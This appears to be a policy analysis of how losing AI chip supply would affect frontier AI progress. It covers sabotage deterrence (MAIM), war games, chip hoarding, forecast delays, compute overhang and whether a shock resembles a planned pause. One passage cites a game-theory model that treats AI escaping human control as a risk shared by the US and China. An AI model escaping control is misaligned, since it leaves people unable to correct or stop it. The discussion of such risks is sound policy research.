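Attacks on AI hardware are central to a proposed system of deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would sabotage any rival that seemed close to dominating the world through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If each side expects sabotage, neither should bid for dominance.

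*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes sabotage escalating from cyberattacks and the corruption of models to the destruction of data centers or AI chip supply chains. A state could therefore deliberately cause the data-center case or the Taiwan case if the threat of sabotage failed to deter its rival.

Destroying data centers would be a slow way to stop a country's AI progress as long as new chips kept coming. Losing even the largest site would set the world's compute back by only about two weeks. Attacking the chip supply would have a much larger effect, but it would also hurt the attacker and its trading partners.

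A shortage would make sabotage more effective. If a tenth of the world's chips were destroyed, replacing them would normally take six weeks. In the Taiwan case, it would take about nine months, because the stock grows by only 15% a year. This would make the threat of sabotage more frightening, which might discourage reckless projects, but it would also give a state that wanted to stop a rival a better reason to carry out the threat.

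MIRI's *Refining MAIM* doubts that the system would be stable. States have not agreed which AI projects would justify an attack and could not easily monitor them, and sabotage might fail to stop progress. The stakes are also so high and uncertain that a state's willingness to attack could change quickly. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. A halt in chip deliveries would make it easier to estimate how much hardware a rival has, but not how good its algorithms are, and algorithms would matter more as hardware stopped growing.

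Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that powerful states would threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right stabilizing measures could turn this impulse into workable deterrence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues for mutual restraint, assurances and resilience rather than threats of preventive war. Resilience seems especially useful against a supply shock, because a country that can replace its losses has less reason to panic, and an attacker has less to gain.

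### What players did in war games

The most extensive set of AI war games includes some disruptions to the chip supply. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, totaling almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. Players took the roles of governments, mainly the United States and China, and technology companies racing to build AI that could transform the world.

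In these games, chip supply disruptions slowed AI progress but did not stop it, and made relations less stable. Players tried to accumulate compute, researchers and data. Conflict over Taiwan was common but did not decide the outcome. Compute was a motive for China's moves against the island in about a third of the most recent games. Companies often promised governments safety but gave it low priority internally. The losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most powerful AI.

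These results come from an organized discussion among the game's three main facilitators, who had also helped design or run it. A game about a race encourages players to race, and they face no real consequences if they lose a fictional war. The sessions are therefore better evidence of what people consider plausible than of how likely it is to happen.

*Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise on Taiwan's chips and the wider economy. Participants from the US executive branch, Congress and industries that use semiconductors considered both a peaceful and a contested attempt by China to unify with Taiwan. The United States gained no advantage in either scenario, and the players found no good short-term response to the loss of chips.

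Most of them had not known how interdependent the supply chain was or how long it would take to replace. This is probably better understood now than it was in 2023, but the United States has become more dependent on Taiwan's AI chips. The RAND researchers concluded that whichever side could better endure the shortage would have the advantage. A side's endurance depends only partly on how much compute it has relative to the other, because a country with plenty of AI chips could still run short of chips for cars, phones and medical equipment.

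China could also stop Taiwan's factories without invading. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) designed a game called Energy Siege to study Chinese options short of war, with teams representing China, Taiwan, the United States, Japan and a group of other partners. Taiwan is vulnerable to pressure on shipping because it imports most of its energy, and to cyberattacks on its power system. A chip shortage that began this way could build gradually, with no single event that clearly called for a military response.

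### What governments do when goods run short

Governments have usually looked after their own industries first. During the chip shortage of 2021, the United States, Germany and Japan asked Taiwan to help their carmakers get more chips. The US Commerce Department also surveyed about 150 companies that used chips (CNAS commentary, 2022). Governments were still learning where the bottlenecks were long after factories had begun to close.

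Shortages can divide allies. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of governments restricted exports of masks and other medical supplies, and Germany and France at first held back shipments even to other EU countries. Those restrictions could end within weeks or months, but AI chips are much harder to make than masks, so a country with spare chips might hold on to them for years.

In 2025, Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer scarce AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China. In 2026, CNAS argued for tighter export controls. Its case is stronger when factories are full, because a chip sold to a rival is then one that a domestic lab can't have, whereas in an ordinary market the manufacturer could make another.

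But governments don't always hoard chips. The United States eased its export controls on the H200 when chips were already scarce, and China restricted imports of the H20 even though its labs needed more compute. China also used its control of rare earth metals and magnets to pressure the United States.

Countries have also started to organize their supplies in groups. According to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, the US-led Pax Silica declaration, formalized in January 2026, aims to strengthen cooperation on chips and had 14 signatories by April, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. In a crisis, members of such a group could share chips and spare parts with each other. They could probably also keep them from China more easily, which would make a shock that hit everyone more like the one-sided case.

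### The case that shared losses could favor cooperation

A chip shortage might make it easier for rivals to slow down together. In the Taiwan case, the United States and China would give up less by agreeing to limit large training runs, because both would have few new chips to train on. Each would also have less reason to fear that the other was about to pull far ahead. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging projects to reduce enmity, and a shortage could make joint projects more attractive because rivals could pool their remaining chips.

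Shared dangers could have a similar effect. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China as players who can end up sabotaging each other. Once Root adds risks that build up for both sides, such as misuse or AI that escapes human control, cooperation to limit the spread of AGI becomes possible. Fearon compares this with the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union realized they both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

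The United States and China agreed in May 2026 that AI safety measures were important, and planned their first official bilateral dialogue on AI for September. A halt in chip deliveries would make one part of an agreement between them easier to check, since each side could estimate how many chips the other had and expect few additions, but it would not show how those chips were being used. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection on AGI, argue that ordinary arms control suits AI badly because military and civilian systems look so similar. They suggest a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognize.

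In Intelligence Rising, good outcomes almost always required cooperation, and agreements that protected each state's independence often helped. But even after players agreed to slow down, they struggled to trust each other and often cheated. A chip shortage would give states another reason to cheat, because a hidden stock would be worth more when nobody could buy replacements.

Cooperation seems most plausible after an earthquake or accident that hurt both countries and was neither's fault. After a blockade, the United States would have to negotiate a slowdown with the government that had caused its losses, and any agreement could look like a reward for the blockade.

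## Whether a supply shock would act as a pause on frontier AI

A supply shock would probably slow frontier AI, but advocates of a pause also want developers to use the extra time to make AI safer and to agree on when work may resume. The evidence on how close a shock would come to such a pause consists of forecasts and arguments.

### What a planned pause would include

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has called for a pause in AI development until alignment and security are in a much better state (reported in Mowshowitz 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable but wants developers to slow down. Supporters call this "pacing," which *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026) defines as controlling when developers build AIs above a given level of capability. In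 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) proposes a pause that would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, along with research that could make smaller runs dangerous, but would let people keep using existing models. A chip shortage would do almost the opposite, because labs could still use their chips for any training run, while high chip rental prices would push out ordinary users.

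A pause also has to bind all the leading developers. Barnett expects states to accept long restraint only if they can check that their rivals are complying. The Taiwan case would make cheating harder, since labs couldn't buy chips that were never made. But Huawei would keep producing chips, and rivals still couldn't see how a lab used the ones it had. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every form of pacing short of switching off the chips needs audits of compute use. Otherwise a lab could do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

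Advocates of a pause also want labs to use the time for safety work. Larsen and Dean would limit the share of compute that a lab uses for capabilities research. In their example, this share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for research that doesn't make models more capable rises from 4% to 11%. In a shortage, managers would have less compute for everything and no obligation to protect safety work.

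Finally, developers need to agree on when to restart. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits that developers would keep until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. A shortage would end when deliveries resumed, whether or not anyone had made AI safer.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) uses "capability restraint" to mean the ability to steer AI development and hold it back when safety requires it. A supply shock could hold development back, but not under anyone's direction.

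### How long a delay forecasters expect

Advocates disagree about how much time is needed. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports that Amodei has argued that even an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, thinks many years are necessary. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's proposal to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040.

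Estimates of the delay from losing Taiwan's chips range from under two years to more than a decade, partly because they measure different things. In a 2023 essay on the chances of transformative AI by 2043, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders expected the loss of TSMC to cause a delay of a handful of years. Nvidia would have to win capacity at Samsung, adapt its designs to Samsung's process and solve early production problems. Chipmakers would then need new fabs to serve all of TSMC's former customers, while the threat of war discouraged investment. Critics replied that Samsung and Intel were only a generation or two behind and that Nvidia had recently used Samsung for some of its GPUs.

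The most pessimistic figure comes from *War in Taiwan and AI timelines*, interviews that Jordan Schneider published in 2022. It predicts that destroying Taiwan's chip industry would cut world chip production to its early-2000s level for perhaps 15 years. The interviewees, a semiconductor lobbyist and a public policy researcher, stressed that engineers' knowledge is harder to replace than buildings. A new fab in Arizona might open within a few years but produce few working chips without Taiwanese staff. Fabs elsewhere also rely on Taiwanese materials.

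*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites that figure alongside an estimate that other companies could catch up with TSMC in 20 months. The post describes its discussion as mostly speculation and calls for proper modeling. Most AI forecasts leave out the possibility of an invasion, but prediction markets cited in the post put the chance at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The post's author thought the first figure was a little high.

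All these figures rest on judgment about the chip industry rather than on a model of AI progress. The 20-month estimate is the easiest to convert into a delay. If 90% of new chips failed to arrive for 20 months, total compute would fall 16 months behind, according to the delay formula. Effective compute would fall about seven months behind if algorithms kept improving threefold a year.

*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* offers a rough model of an invasion based on the assumptions of AI 2027, including that about half of past progress came from better algorithms. If an invasion halted the other half, work that would normally take 30 months would take 60, before counting any help from AIs that do research.

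Whether a supply shock would act as a pause depends largely on how much of the compute needed for very capable AI already exists. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote before most of the chips now in use were made. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI to be able to fully automate AI research sometime in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. If they are right, a shock would have to come very soon to change that date much.

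### Why Anthropic's six-week delay barely matters in the model

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the decision.

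The AI Futures Project's model suggests that Anthropic's postponement of a pretraining run will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay is short because only the pretraining run had to wait. Anthropic's researchers could keep running experiments with help from existing models and apply what they learned to the postponed run. The effect is about the same as slowing all AI progress by 5–7% for six weeks.

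Other measures have much larger effects in the project's models. A waiting period would stop a lab from using a new model for AI research until some time after finishing it.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later |
| 60–90-day waiting period | 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later |

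A waiting period has more effect than postponing one training run because it applies to every new AI model. Gould and Bostock used the same project's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

Limiting compute for research would delay progress much more. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration in AI progress driven by AI doing AI research) by a year.

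An industry-wide shock would be more like this cap than like Anthropic's delay, because labs would have less compute for experiments as well as training. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) notes that a cap slows progress immediately, while limits on using new models bring more of their benefit later. The data-center case would also have an immediate effect, but in the Taiwan case the shortage would build over months.

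The AI Futures Project's published forecasts don't cover a supply shock. Its model uses a fixed projection of compute growth, about 180% a year (ronbodkin, 2026, *AI Takeoff*). A supply shock would largely stop that growth.

### How much a shortage would slow research

A simpler model can give a rough answer. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

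labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If research labor stays at its planned level and a lab cuts research in proportion to its other work, the equation gives these results:

| Event | Share of planned research compute left | Research speed compared with plan |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center case, first day | 90% | 95% |
| One lab loses 40% of its chips | 60% | 79% |
| Taiwan case, after a year | 46% | 71% |
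| Research share cut from 64% to 15% | 23% | 52% |

In the Taiwan case, research would run at an average of 84% of its planned speed during the year. If algorithms normally improve threefold a year, effective compute would end up almost six months behind. The delay would be closer to seven months if AI systems did all the research and their labor shrank in line with compute. Both delays are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for.

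The exponents in the equation are uncertain, but some evidence suggests that research compute matters. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, guessed that AI caused about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after counting the extra compute that Anthropic would have given its researchers to make use of AI's help. If so, a chip shortage would slow research more than METR's figure suggests. But Tadepalli's simulations with a fixed supply of chips produced a self-sustaining acceleration about half the time, so even a complete halt in deliveries might not prevent one.

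Timing could matter even more. According to ronbodkin, the AI Futures Project's median date for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work is July 2027. If Taiwan's factories stopped in January and deliveries fell by 90% in April, software research would be only about four days behind by July, or nine if AI labor also shrank in line with compute. ronbodkin's own model assumes that AI improves more slowly at judging which research is valuable, and gives a date of February 2029. In that case, the same shortage would have time to cause a delay of months.

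### Whether progress would jump when chips returned

Many critics of a pause worry about a compute overhang, a stock of unused chips or methods that would let AI advance suddenly once a limit was lifted. For a supply shock, the argument goes as follows:

1. Chip deliveries stop, but researchers keep discovering better methods, including some that they can't use fully without more chips.
2. Demand builds up. Companies save the money they would have spent on chips and finish data centers that stand empty.
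3. Deliveries resume, and companies install far more chips than usual within a few months.
4. Labs combine those chips with the new methods, and AI improves faster than it would have without the shock. Safety researchers and governments have less time to respond to each advance.

The last step matters because some periods may be more valuable for safety than others. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that researchers can do much of their most useful work once very powerful systems exist, and that governments often respond only after they see what a technology can do. A shock that added six months before such systems exist but removed three months from the period afterwards could therefore make things worse. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume from a worse position.

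In the Taiwan case, how much progress sped up after the halt would depend on how quickly the factories recovered. If production returned to its old trend after a year, the stock of chips would grow 4.3-fold in the second year instead of the usual 2.5-fold. If algorithms improved at a steady rate, effective compute would grow at 61% of its usual pace during the halt and 126% during the recovery. But at the end of the second year, the world would still have less compute than planned.

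If recovery were slow and production restarted at its pre-shock level, the stock of compute would grow 2.3-fold in the second year, slightly less than usual, rather than jumping. A slow recovery is more likely if the shock damages fabs, because new ones take years to build.

A rapid recovery might also lack funding. Insurance Journal (2026) reports an estimate that a US-China war over Taiwan would reduce China's GDP by 11% and US GDP by 6.6% in the first year. It also warns that stock markets heavily exposed to AI could crash. Cloud companies might then be unable to afford large chip purchases.

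The risk of a jump would be greatest if a blockade stopped TSMC from shipping chips but not from making them. If a year's output then left Taiwan at once, the world's stock of chips could more than double as fast as data centers could install them. But a strict blockade would probably also stop production by cutting off imported energy and materials.

Most proposals for a planned pause would also create overhangs. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* applies its results to pauses that mostly slow software, while companies could keep buying chips. In a supply shock, chips would be scarce while software kept improving. Labs could use most new methods immediately on the chips they had, so fewer unused methods would accumulate than under a rule against training better models.

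*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) accepts that methods discovered during a slowdown could leak, be stolen or allow very quick catch-up growth. It argues that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if faster progress later does more damage than the extra time does good. That seems right, but a year's delay might not be worth a faster recovery if labs spent it fighting over chips rather than preparing for the next generation of AI.

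The overhang is therefore a weak objection in the Taiwan case if factories are damaged, and a stronger one if production can quickly return to its old trend. It hardly applies in the data-center case, because new chips keep arriving.

### How a shortage could intensify racing

A shock could slow AI progress while making each step more dangerous. Companies and governments would have reason to hoard chips they could not replace. Barnett warns that states expecting limits on AI might stockpile compute in advance, and that inspectors would have difficulty finding chips hidden in military sites. A government that started keeping a secret reserve after one shortage would be harder to include in a later agreement.

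War would add to the secrecy. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that leaders who recognized the importance of advanced AI during a conflict might start secret national projects and attack each other's fabs and data centers, leaving little room for safety research or cooperation. Barnett adds that fighting between the United States and China would make even basic diplomacy infeasible. Each side might also want advanced AI more, in the hope of gaining a decisive military advantage.

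A government could use emergency powers to decide who gets chips, and would probably favor military and intelligence work. This could reduce the number of competing labs, which usually makes a race safer in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. But officials who had taken chips from hospitals and businesses to win a war might be impatient with a safety team that wanted to delay an AI model.

A shock could also make the United States less willing to slow down deliberately. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the country can slow down and keep its real advantage over China, which is having about nine times as much compute rather than being a few months ahead in research. As AI systems do more of the work, extra compute gives a country more researchers and workers. The Taiwan case would stop the compute advantage from growing and probably reduce it. American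 officials who saw this happening might cut safety work to preserve their lead in models.

Labs might respond more calmly because they would lose little ground to each other. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab that delays alone gives up much of its lead, and the AI Futures Project estimates that this gives the world two or three days of extra time. In the Taiwan case, every American lab would be short of new chips, so each could slow down with less fear of falling behind.

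However, a forced slowdown is not evidence of a government's intentions. Lifland wants the United States to pause research partly to show China that it is serious about a deal. China could not draw that conclusion from an American slowdown caused by a chip shortage.

A severe enough conflict could still delay AI by years. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* notes that the two countries might sabotage each other so thoroughly that neither could build very advanced AI for a long time. This would be a pause only in the sense that development had stopped, with no agreement on how to restart it safely.

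### How the three cases compare with a pause

The data-center case would not pause the industry. Research would be about 5% slower at first and would then recover. But if a single lab lost 40% of its chips, its research would slow by about a fifth, several times the effect that the model gives for Anthropic's delay. Its rivals would keep working, so the lab would have a strong reason to cut corners to catch up. An accident would mainly change the ranking of the labs. After an attack, fear of another one would probably intensify the race more than the loss of chips slowed it.

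The Taiwan case comes closest to a pause. It would affect almost every leading lab, and a one-year halt might delay AI by about half a year, or longer if factories recovered slowly. The benefit would depend heavily on the cause. An earthquake would leave governments and labs the most room to agree on limits, but they would have to act quickly. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* argues that companies and governments need to prepare for cooperation in advance, or they will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. If governments and labs already had a way to audit each other's compute, they could turn the shortage into a real pause. Otherwise, progress would probably just slow until the factories recovered.

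Losing Taiwan's chip supply to a war or blockade would be much more dangerous than losing it another way, even if AI slowed just as much. The conflict would make it hardest for the US and Chinese governments to negotiate just when they most needed to, and they would still have millions of chips to use for military AI. Racing seems more likely than a useful pause.

A one-sided supply shock would slow frontier progress only if it hit the leading countries or labs. Cutting China off from hardware completely would slow American progress little, if at all, and would do little to ease the race between American labs.

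If the United States lost access to new chips and China did not, frontier progress would slow at first, because American labs lead it. But those labs could still train new models on their large stock of existing chips, and they would expect their advantage to shrink every month. That would give them more reason to use the chips quickly than to wait for better safety methods, so this version of the one-sided case would be the least like a pause.
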